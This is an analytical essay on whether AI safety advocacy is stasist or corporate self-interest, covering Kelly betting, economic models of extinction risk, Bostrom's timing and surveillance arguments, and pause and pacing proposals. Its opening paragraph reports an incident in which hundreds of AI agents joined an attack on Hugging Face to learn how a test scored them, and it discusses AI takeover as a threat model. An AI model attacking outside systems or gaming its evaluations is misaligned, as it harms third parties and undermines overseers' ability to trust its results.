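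Readers at The Roots of Progress objected that hardly anyone wants no safety at all. One wrote that the real complaint is about too much safety too soon, because nobody can design good safeguards for systems that do not exist yet, and present models had "almost no control" over anything. That was a reasonable description of early chatbots, but it is now out of date. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises an outside investigation of OpenAI's accident in July 2026, in which some 1,200 AI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how a test was scoring them. Engineers can now study real failures, though it is less clear whether the lessons will carry over to superhuman AI.

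In his replies, Crawford agreed that it would be bad to centralise control of AI, over-regulate it or pause it. He used nuclear safety as an example. He considered containment structures good engineering, and part of the reason the accident at Three Mile Island caused no casualties. He considered the American approval system bad policy, because its officials had no incentive to balance costs against benefits. His argument defends advocates who want to test and engineer AI, but he would not extend it to Krueger or Elmore, who want to stop. They could answer that nobody has yet built a containment structure for superhuman AI, and that a careful engineer would not start the reactor without one.

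### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition only on superintelligence, which it distinguishes from the rest of AI. Its preamble opens with the hope that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", and then separately describes superintelligence as AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signatories did not ask anyone to give up the beneficial uses of AI that Siefring cites, which are medical imaging, drug discovery and tutoring for struggling pupils.

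The line between better tools and superintelligence is harder to draw in practice than in principle. Companies build general models, and a model that helps a doctor read a scan may also help to design its successor. The Statement gives no test for when work on a better tool becomes work on superintelligence. Experts disagree about where the line falls, since about 6 per cent of the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought that superintelligence already existed. To enforce a prohibition, a government would have to pick a measurable threshold, and a cautious threshold would probably cover useful tools as well.

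The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 goes further. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, it would ban superintelligence and halt "advanced" AI until a new federal regulator had set rules. In a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68 per cent supported the plan, as did 63 per cent of Republicans. The pollsters described the ban and the halt together, so the poll does not measure support for the ban alone. Someone who signed the Statement for the sake of AI tools would have good reason to oppose the halt.

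### Allies who dislike AI

Sanders has also called for a moratorium on new data centres, which house the computers that run AI. Many people who oppose data centres are worried about electricity bills, water or noise, and would object just as much whatever the computers were used for. Townhall's *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (2026) mocks the "odd" coalition that now wants AI to slow down, which includes the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, Sanders, and people who want a federal agency for anything new. Steve Bannon signed the Statement on Superintelligence.

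Some people who fear AI do fit the critics' description. Elmore admits that some would be wary even of AI that went well, because they distrust social change and fear that more convenience will make life less human. Advocates disagree about whether to work with them. One advocate, who left his job to work on catastrophic risks and describes himself as temperamentally in favor of building things, thinks complaints about AI's water and energy use are greatly overstated. But the people making those complaints want AI to slow down, as he does, and successful political movements usually need allies with different values. He is torn about allying with them because the same habit of dwelling on the drawbacks of anything new has harmed housing and nuclear power.

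An alliance is weak evidence of what its members believe. Guillaume Verdon signed the MisAnthropic Statement alongside leaders of PauseAI, and nobody concludes that he wants a pause. An alliance is better evidence of what a movement may bring about, because advocates who win a law with the votes of people who dislike all AI may struggle to keep it narrow or repeal it later.

Other people are encouraging this mood too. In *AI Could Be Dangerous*, Kinzinger blames much of the anger at data centres on the industry, particularly on Altman's predictions that AI would eliminate huge amounts of human work. He argues that the industry has no right to complain about anger it helped cause.

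### The corporate-plot charge

Other critics suspect AI companies of greed rather than fear of technology. *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* (Goble, 2026) reports that the investor Michael Burry calls the companies' warnings self-serving "hype and puffery". On this theory, warning that a product might kill everyone helps sell it, because the warning implies that the product is capable enough to do work such as accounting. A second theory is that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms such as plagiarism. The most popular theory is that the companies are seeking regulatory capture.

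Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes that case. The columnist cites the precedent of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new trunk airline, one that could compete on the main routes. He notes that Amodei, in his September essay, asks for outside audits but does not mention product liability. An audit is a fixed cost, whereas liability grows with what a product does and would cost Anthropic more. He also quotes Sacks on the evaluators' ties to Anthropic. Sacks singles out METR, the group Amodei named as a model.

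The companies do have reason to fear competition from open-weight models. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that these models trailed the best closed American ones by just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run, and many come from China.

Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger whose readers include many effective altruists, considers all three theories "clearly false" and replies with three arguments in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*.

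Alexander's first argument is that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents he says were mostly academics, and says 72 per cent of them wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he quit OpenAI, although it could have cost him $2 million in equity. Yann LeCun, who shared Hinton's award, is not worried, though Alexander points out that he runs an AI company himself. The survey results do not compare academics with company staff, so they don't show that the two groups are "just as worried". But the argument does not need them to be, because a fear this common among people with no financial stake is unlikely to have started as marketing.

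His second argument is that Amodei was interested in AI risk before he had a commercial interest in AI. On 27 October 2013, Amodei took part in a long discussion of AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested that AI laboratories form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. Amodei was looking for a way to make competitors cooperate nine years before he published his essays on pacing. The 2013 discussion also disproves Hot Air's claim that the AI safety industry is "a creature of Amodei and his associates", because Yudkowsky was already campaigning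 when Amodei had no company to promote.

Alexander's third argument is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". This has some merit, because the warnings have encouraged a bill that would outlaw the companies' most ambitious product. Townhall's columnist himself also mentions a report that Anthropic would list the backlash against AI as a risk to its investors. But foolish plots happen, and executives may have expected to control the alarm they raised. The warnings also did not keep investors away from Anthropic's stock market listing. The third argument is Alexander's weakest, and the first two do not depend on it.

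### Sincere people with something to gain

The dates Alexander cites show that Amodei's fears came before his business, but not why he prefers one remedy to another. Someone who sincerely wants to reduce a risk may still choose the remedy that costs his own company least, without realizing it. That could explain Amodei's silence on liability, or he may think that compensation is useless after an extinction.

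Several critics now accept that many AI safety advocates are sincere. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many views on AI safety are "very genuinely held", but he thinks that commercial considerations also play a large part. *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, an essay in The Dossier, accepts that most of the people it attacks are sincere but objects to the power they want. Crawford calls coalitions of sincere and self-interested advocates "bootleggers and Baptists", an old phrase for the smugglers who profited from bans on alcohol and the preachers who wanted the bans for moral reasons. Those were different people, but the head of an AI company can support regulation for moral reasons and also profit from it.

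Some people at AI labs say as much. SMARTmania reports that Palisade Research, a non-profit that shares many of the advocates' fears, filmed interviews with 22 current and former lab staff and has released 12 of them. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda, who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative.

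Advocates with good motives can also overlook the risks of regulation. In a comment on *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that advocates of regulation had not thought much about how regulatory capture might make the danger from AI worse. Others who work on AI policy say that nearly all the serious people they know have considered it. Both sides are generalising from their acquaintances, so the text of the proposals is better evidence of who is right.

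## When would someone who wants growth still slow AI down?

A person can want growth, accept risk and still refuse a bet with good odds because the stake is too large. Suppose a gambler has $1,000 and can bet as often as he likes, at even money, on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. If he stakes everything on each of ten bets, his expected wealth grows to about $6,200. But that average comes entirely from a 0.6 per cent chance of winning all ten and ending with $1,024,000, because a single loss leaves him with nothing.

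In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published a formula for choosing how much to bet. It maximises the expected logarithm of the gambler's wealth, which makes his money grow fastest in the long run. For even-money bets, he subtracts his chance of losing from his chance of winning and stakes that share of his current money. Here that is 60 minus 40, or 20 per cent. If he wins six bets out of ten, the most likely result, he finishes with about $1,220. If he had staked half his money each time, the same six wins would have left him with about $710, so he would have lost money on favourable bets by betting too much.

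### Staking a civilisation

Scott Alexander applies the Kelly criterion to technology in "Kelly Bets on Civilization" (2023). He was replying to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who believes that the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s did great harm, though they felt certain they were saving the world. Alexander accepts the example. He thinks that petrol, refrigerants and medicines were excellent bets even though some inventions hurt people, and that a society that refused all such bets would be far worse off. A society can lose one of these bets and still make the next. In his view, a technology that could kill everyone is different because developing it stakes the whole of civilisation, and a Kelly bettor never stakes everything, however good the odds.

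Whether AI resembles that kind of bet depends partly on how it develops. Companies release one model after another, and so far people have seen how each one turned out before betting on the next. Kelly's formula allows a long series of small bets, so a critic can use it to defend step-by-step development. This defence works only if every failure leaves survivors to learn from it. Small risks also add up. If each of 50 new models carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving all 50 would be only about 60 per cent.

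Refusing to build AI may also put civilisation at risk. Someone who thinks that nuclear war is much more likely than AI to destroy civilisation, and that AI could help prevent such a war, will see refusing as the reckless choice.

Kelly's reasoning is too strict to settle the question. It values wealth by its logarithm, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a bettor who followed it would refuse even a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing everything, whatever the prize. People accept small risks of death whenever they cross a road. At the other extreme, a gambler who values his millionth dollar as much as his first should stake everything on every favorable bet. A sensible answer requires some estimate of how much people value extra wealth compared with staying alive.

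### How much risk is wealth worth?

Economists have such estimates, and *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses them to calculate how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. Charles Jones, who studies economic growth at Stanford, was surprised by his results, according to SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise*.

In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. Society should keep using AI as long as

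(annual risk of extinction) × (value of a year of life) < (annual growth),

with the value of life measured in years of consumption. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, the cost is 1 per cent of six, or 6 per cent of a year's consumption. The gain is 10 per cent, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2 per cent, the cost is 12 per cent, and society should stop at once.

Even if the risk of extinction is only 1 per cent a year, society should eventually stop using AI. As people get richer, each extra dollar adds less to their well-being, so a year of life becomes worth more to them relative to further growth. Once a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, the risk is no longer worthwhile. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with gamma (γ). If gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount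 to well-being, and society should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If gamma is 2, extra consumption loses its value faster, and society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57 per cent richer and has run a 4 per cent risk.

Kelly's bettor and the most risk-tolerant society in Jones's model both value wealth by its logarithm, but the bettor refuses any chance of ruin and the society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. They differ because Kelly's formula assigns ruin a value of minus infinity, while Jones assigns extinction a value of zero. Jones's assumption is more realistic for individuals, who do risk their lives for money.

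His second model treats the danger as a single gamble that society takes when it adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that society should accept. "Unlimited wealth" means a singularity, in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite.

| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
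| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When gamma is 2, well-being has a ceiling. On Jones's numbers, an average American's life today scores 6, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7. A person should therefore accept at most a one-in-seven chance of dying in exchange for infinite wealth. Jones's limit is half of this, about 7 per cent, because ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would provide half the benefit anyway.

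The ceiling on the value of extra wealth does not apply to longer lives, since an extra year of good life counts in full. Jones supposes that AI might halve the death rate from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With gamma at 2, the acceptable risk then rises to about 30 per cent. So the case for taking large risks with AI depends much more on medical gains than on wealth. The median AI researcher puts the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent, which is too high to accept for wealth alone but low enough if success would also double the human lifespan.

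Jones calls his annual risks of 1 and 2 per cent "completely made up", yet in his first model, doubling the risk changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none. Even people who agreed on the risk would not all agree on the policy. Poor people gain more from extra consumption, so they can reasonably accept a greater chance of death than rich people can. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Many would consider the first far worse, so they should accept less risk than his tables allow.

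Jones acknowledges that his second model also leaves out an important option. In the model, society either adopts AI now or never does, but it could instead wait until engineers have made AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's work to include pauses. A correction added in August 2025 fixed a coding error and showed that the best policy does include a pause in some cases.

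### Do future generations count?

Jones finds that someone who cares more about people not yet born would accept less risk of extinction if AI brings only wealth, because they have more to lose. With gamma at 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk for unlimited wealth from 7 per cent to 3 per cent, and the figure approaches zero as the discount rate falls to zero. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 per cent to 91 per cent, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. The 91 per cent figure assumes that the choice is between AI now and never. A society with a very long future could wait a century for longer lives and lose almost nothing.

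The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He estimated that if humanity could settle the nearby galaxies, each second of delay would forgo at least 100 trillion possible human lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, even a long delay would waste only a tiny part of what they could support, while extinction would waste all of it. Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

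Other dangers limit how long it makes sense to wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching superhuman AI against the danger that something else destroys civilisation first. Delay is worthwhile as long as the proportional increase in the chance of a safe launch each year is greater than the chance of another disaster that year. If threats such as nuclear war and engineered diseases have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, waiting is worthwhile only while it cuts the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points a year. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more risk.

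In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. About 170,000 of them die every day. He therefore rejects the comparison of AI to Russian roulette and instead compares it to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease. The patient deciding whether to have it may die in surgery but will certainly die without it.

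His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If the chance that AI kills everyone is x, building it lengthens the average life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

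The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom already accepted that speed matters to someone who counts only existing people, because those people need to live long enough to benefit. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a warning that it omits other important factors, and in a reply to a reader that appears to be his, Bostrom says he would not argue that the person-affecting view is the correct one. Someone who wants to slow AI for the sake of future generations can therefore accept every calculation in the new paper.

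But most governments and voters care far more about living people than about the inhabitants of distant galaxies, so the new question is probably closer to the one they will ask. It also exposes a conflict among the living, because the old and the ill may die during a delay that does little harm to a healthy 25-year-old. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want AI sooner, and that a policy that gives priority to the worst off should move faster.

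### What a delay has to achieve

Most patients would wait six months for a much better surgeon, and living people might likewise benefit from delaying AI if safety research lowers the risk every year. Bostrom calculates how long they should wait. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best delay is about eight months. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, it is more than nine years, and at 5 per cent there should be no delay. By the formula in his appendix, delay at this rate of progress is worthwhile only while the risk is above about 19 per cent.

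People who discount the future should accept a longer delay to AI, because discounting makes centuries of extra life count for less while the danger of dying soon keeps nearly all its weight. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the best delay for a starting risk of 20 per cent rises from eight months to two and a half years. Risk aversion usually lengthens the delay too. Bostrom observes that few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately.

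One of Bostrom's simplifications makes short delays look more harmful than they are. To give people 40 more years on average, he assumes that 2.5 per cent of them die every year. In fact, 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. The rate is lower because many people are young and will not die for decades. A year's delay now would therefore lose less than a third as many lives as the model assumes. Under the same formula with the real death rate, waiting is better while the risk is above about 6 per cent, at least for the first few years. Someone who shares the median researcher's estimate of 10 per cent would launch at once using Bostrom's death rate but should wait using the real one, even if he cares only about people now alive.

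All of this assumes that delay makes AI safer. If safety research achieved nothing, waiting would only add deaths. In Bostrom's simplest model, society should then launch immediately at any risk up to 95 per cent, but never at 99 per cent. Slow progress on safety can therefore be a reason to hurry, which is uncomfortable for advocates who support a pause because they think nobody knows how to make AI safe. They can reply that they are thinking of future generations, or that the risk is close to 100 per cent.

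The timing of a pause may matter as much as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a company has built a superhuman system and before it deploys it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, then 25 per cent a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The best pause then lasts between about four and 16 months for starting risks from 5 to 50 per cent. He recommends moving quickly until such systems exist and being ready to slow down afterwards. In many of his scenarios, it would even be best to speed up the earlier stage.

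Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, regards Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The label fits Bostrom's advice for the years before superhuman AI arrives, but he then advises a pause. The better objection is that his plan works only if someone can stop at the right moment. A company that has raced for years may have a rival a few weeks behind, and it might not recognise the moment. Bostrom notes that a leading company can pause voluntarily only until a competitor catches up, and that the leaders are only months apart.

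Governments could hold a pause for longer, but Bostrom lists many ways it might go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to support a later one that would have helped. Work may move to less careful developers or, if the rules exempt national security, to the military. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, making later progress more sudden than it would have been without one. Advocates may also lose credibility if governments ignore their warnings and no disaster follows. Bostrom does not estimate how likely these problems are, so his list does not show that pauses do more harm than good on average, only that a year of delay will not necessarily bring a year's worth of safety.

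### Standing still is not safe

Lewis Anslow has named a common mistake in arguments for delay, the tendency to "treat technological stagnation as safer than technological acceleration". *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a post that takes up his idea, describes the mistake as assuming that if technology stays the same, society will too. Its main example is nuclear power. The activists who delayed it wanted to protect the environment, but demand for electricity kept growing, and power companies burned more coal to meet it. To the extent that the activists succeeded, they harmed the environment.

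Much would likewise continue during an AI pause. Companies would keep finding new uses for existing models, so disinformation and the automation of office work would go on. The post adds that stopping would sacrifice productivity gains that might fund a basic income for people who lost their jobs. Diseases, wars and accidents would keep killing people. Critics who make this argument are right that advocates of a pause should count these harms and losses.

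But the fallacy is to treat delay as free of risk, and a person can avoid it and still favour delay. The post itself describes the choice as a trade-off between two sets of risks. The nuclear example also gives AI's supporters limited help. Coal smoke has killed a great many people, but the countries that rejected nuclear power survived and can still build reactors today, so in Kelly's terms they lost a bet but kept most of their bankroll.

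A needless delay to AI should be easier to correct than a disaster, although the correction would come too late for anyone who died waiting. The main danger is that the delay never ends. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. Even perfectly rational people could keep delaying. If the officials in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, each new group may prefer to leave the risk to its successors. A supporter of growth who accepts a delay therefore has good reason to ask in advance what evidence would end it and who could refuse to end it.

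## Which safety proposals centralise control?

Any rule that delays AI gives somebody the power to end the delay. Safety proposals differ greatly in how much of this power they create and who would hold it, and Toner thinks the debate should be about those differences. She rejects the charge that safety advocates are timid or against technology, but she considers some of their policies stasist and thinks critics sense this even when they describe it badly.

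Toner gives four main examples. Many advocates assumed for years that fewer leading AI projects would be safer, and that one might be safest. Many want nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain dangerous capabilities. In 2023 they briefly pushed for licences to train the most advanced models. They also like to ask one another for a "theory of victory", a strategy that works backwards from a desired end state. Nearly every one Toner has heard involves a single project, and advocates usually put off the question of what should happen after that project wins.

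She also has an argument for the critics, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A dynamic society needs human agency. An economy full of invention would not count as dynamic if AI systems ran it and people were dead or powerless.
2. Superhuman AI could end human agency. A few people could use it to take power and keep it, AI systems could take over, or people could gradually give up the ability to steer their own future.
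3. Critics could therefore defeat every stasist proposal and still lose the dynamic society they wanted to protect.
4. A safety measure that prevented these outcomes by massively concentrating power would also destroy that society.
5. So people who want a dynamic future need protection from superhuman AI that does not put a few people in charge of everyone else.

The argument depends on the prediction about superhuman AI, so a critic who expects AI to remain an ordinary tool can reject it. Libertarians who accept the prediction will find the argument much harder to resist, because they can hardly say that human agency doesn't matter. They can still weigh the dangers differently. Toner cites the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who takes the potential power of advanced AI seriously but fears centralised power more than a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with people's.

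### The urn of inventions

Toner's least favourite paper on existential risk is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in 2019. It compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

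Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. But Leo Szilard did not know that in 1933, when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk, and Bostrom considers it luck that bombs turned out to be hard to make. His argument proceeds from this example to worldwide surveillance:

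1. If people keep inventing, they may eventually draw a black ball. Bostrom regards this as an open question but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.
2. The world is in a "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Human motives also vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
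3. If mass destruction became easy enough, some of those people would cause it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, which would mean more than 8,000 people worldwide.
4. Milder measures would not be enough. Halting all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Secrets leak, or somebody else rediscovers them. Even halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a small number could still do enough damage.
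5. States would therefore have to watch everyone closely enough to interrupt an attack while somebody was preparing it. A state that refused would endanger all the others, so some authority would need the power to compel it.
6. Such a system would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. Humanity therefore has a reason to create the capacity for surveillance and global governance in advance.

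In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom describes a possible system of global surveillance. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI software monitors the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. If the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, covering everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world income.

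As Toner remarks, it would be hard to invent a more stasist policy. She is unsure whether Bostrom meant to recommend it or only to explore an idea. He makes it fairly clear that he is offering one reason for surveillance and leaving most of the reasons against it to others. He does warn that surveillance could help despots survive rebellions, and that a world government with a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. Toner also thinks the paper's tone pervades many parts of the safety community, and her complaint is more persuasive as a criticism of that influence.

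Toner has three replies to the argument. The first is that if black balls are real, humanity is probably doomed anyway. This conclusion is hasty, because Bostrom describes how a society might survive one. Her second reply is better. She says advocates fixate on remedies for black balls and neglect the harm those remedies would do if there were no black balls. Bostrom says the hypothesis justifies surveillance only to the extent that it is probable, but surveillance would do just as much harm if the hypothesis were false. Third, Toner suspects that many dangerous technologies are dark grey, so that their effects depend on laws and institutions. Nuclear weapons support this view. Nine states have them, but no one has used one in war since 1945, and Bostrom gives treaties and efforts against proliferation part of the credit.

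The paper's case for surveillance is mainly about weapons that individuals could use, which critics who quote it against AI safety tend to miss. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence in another category, where a few powerful actors have an incentive to do something dangerous. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing to a rival willing to take greater risks. Watching ordinary citizens would not solve this, so his remedy is global governance. That would still centralise power, but inspecting a few companies is much less intrusive than putting a camera around everybody's neck. This difference would largely disappear if superhuman AI became cheap enough to build at home.

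### A landscape instead of an urn

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim considers Bostrom's urn metaphor too simple. He compares civilisation to a robot in a dangerous landscape that also contains rewards. The robot can stay where it has found rewards or explore further and risk a trap. It can also avoid the areas where traps seem most likely, whereas someone drawing from an urn has no idea what will come out. Bostrom acknowledges this limitation and suggests imagining balls whose textures hint at their colours.

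Manheim's landscape also has a danger that a single draw from the urn cannot represent. The robot may dig so much that the ground collapses, even though each hole was harmless. In his simplest model, a system fails if any one of its parts fails. If the parts fail independently with probabilities F₁, F₂ and so on, the chance that the whole system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)(1 − F₃)…

If parts fail independently and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 10 per cent with ten parts and 63 per cent with a hundred. People may not know that they depend on a part until it breaks. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down.

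From such cases, Manheim hypothesises that continued technological development makes civilisation more and more fragile until its collapse is almost certain. He lists the conditions this requires, including that new technology keeps sacrificing resilience for efficiency and that failures spread from one system to another. Either trend could reverse, so the hypothesis remains a conjecture.

If he is right, surveillance would not reduce this danger, because nobody intends the collapse. He thinks some forms of central control could plausibly help, including global governance and limits on technology. But the paint factory example is a good argument against depending on a single AI project, because a flaw in that project's system would appear everywhere at once. Manheim has since revised the landscape to include regions that pull a society in and that it can never leave. Extinction and perpetual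 dictatorship are both such regions, so the two outcomes Toner wants to avoid belong to the same category.

### Seven proposals and Postrel's rules

The table compares seven safety proposals with Postrel's five rules for a society that learns. Toner herself matched transparency, audits and whistleblower protection to some of the rules. The other verdicts extend her approach, and readers could reasonably dispute several of them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

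| Proposal | Lets people act on their own knowledge | Applies general rules | Supports reliable commitments | Protects criticism and competition | Leaves room for competing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single AGI project | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Licences for training | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| MIRI's treaty | No | Mostly | Yes, if inspectors can verify it | No | No |
| Coordinated pacing | Partly | Partly | Yes, if outsiders can verify it | Partly | Partly |
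| Transparency laws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audits | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, if there are several auditors |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No effect |

A single project to build advanced AI would centralise control the most. Much of the case for it comes from "Racing to the Precipice", a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, teams race to build AI and each can go faster by neglecting safety. The temptation to do so grows with the number of teams, so a lone team would be the safest. A single project would also be easier to oversee. But if it made a mistake, no rival could demonstrate a better way, and researchers who disagreed with its leaders could not take their ideas elsewhere. The safety benefit is also uncertain, because merging the American laboratories would still leave them racing against China's.

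Licensing would keep several developers but make each ask permission. "Frontier AI Regulation", the 2023 paper that introduced the idea, offered it as one option among several. Toner recalls that policy specialists concerned with existential risk nevertheless treated it as their standard recommendation for months. She helped organise two workshops on the subject that August and concluded that licensing was not feasible, at least then.

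Officials deciding whether to license the training of a model would have to judge the applicant's plans, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A drug company, by contrast, can submit trial results when it applies for a licence to sell a drug. Officials might also take too long. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. A training licence resembles a building code if anyone who meets published conditions gets one, but it is closer to the permits that de Soto's team studied in Peru if officials may refuse for reasons of their own.

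MIRI's proposed treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, far fewer than today's leading models need. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep them in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. The treaty does slightly better than licensing at setting general rules, even though it forbids much more. Its numerical limit applies equally to everybody, so officials cannot use it to favour one company. But the treaty would also restrict some research, and somebody would have to decide when superintelligence was safe enough to build.

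Sixteen such chips fit into two servers, so inspectors would have to look for fairly small equipment. If better algorithms allowed dangerous training on even less hardware, the limit would have to fall and the inspections would come closer to the surveillance that Bostrom describes. MIRI concedes that its treaty would open some paths to authoritarian power, but believes the present course carries more of that risk.

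Keep The Future Human proposes a narrower ban, which would cover AGI and superintelligence but allow specialised systems, passive "oracles" that answer questions, and some general systems at the human level. This would leave much more room for invention. But targeting the danger more narrowly may give officials more discretion, because they would have to judge how autonomous, general and intelligent a system was, whereas MIRI's limit only requires them to count operations.

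### Pacing or a cartel?

Coordinated pacing can range from voluntary commitments to legal requirements. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper about what developers should do when a model is found to have dangerous capabilities, describes four versions. In the mildest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. They could also agree in advance to pause under certain conditions, or hire the same auditor and all pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests. In the strictest version, the law requires developers to test their models and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

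The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which employees of AI companies signed in July 2026, calls for the ability to slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. A means of slowing down could be as loose as a hotline between companies or as strict as a government order, so people who support the letter may want very different institutions.

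In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants capabilities to grow more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes his three steps. Outside evaluators would get the same access to a company's systems as its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would eventually extend the coordination to authoritarian countries.

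Agreements among competitors to hold back production usually break antitrust law, and the companies have asked for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call that request a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that pacing would protect Anthropic from smaller rivals. But it also quotes Amodei explaining that he prefers "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies" because regulation covers companies unwilling to cooperate.

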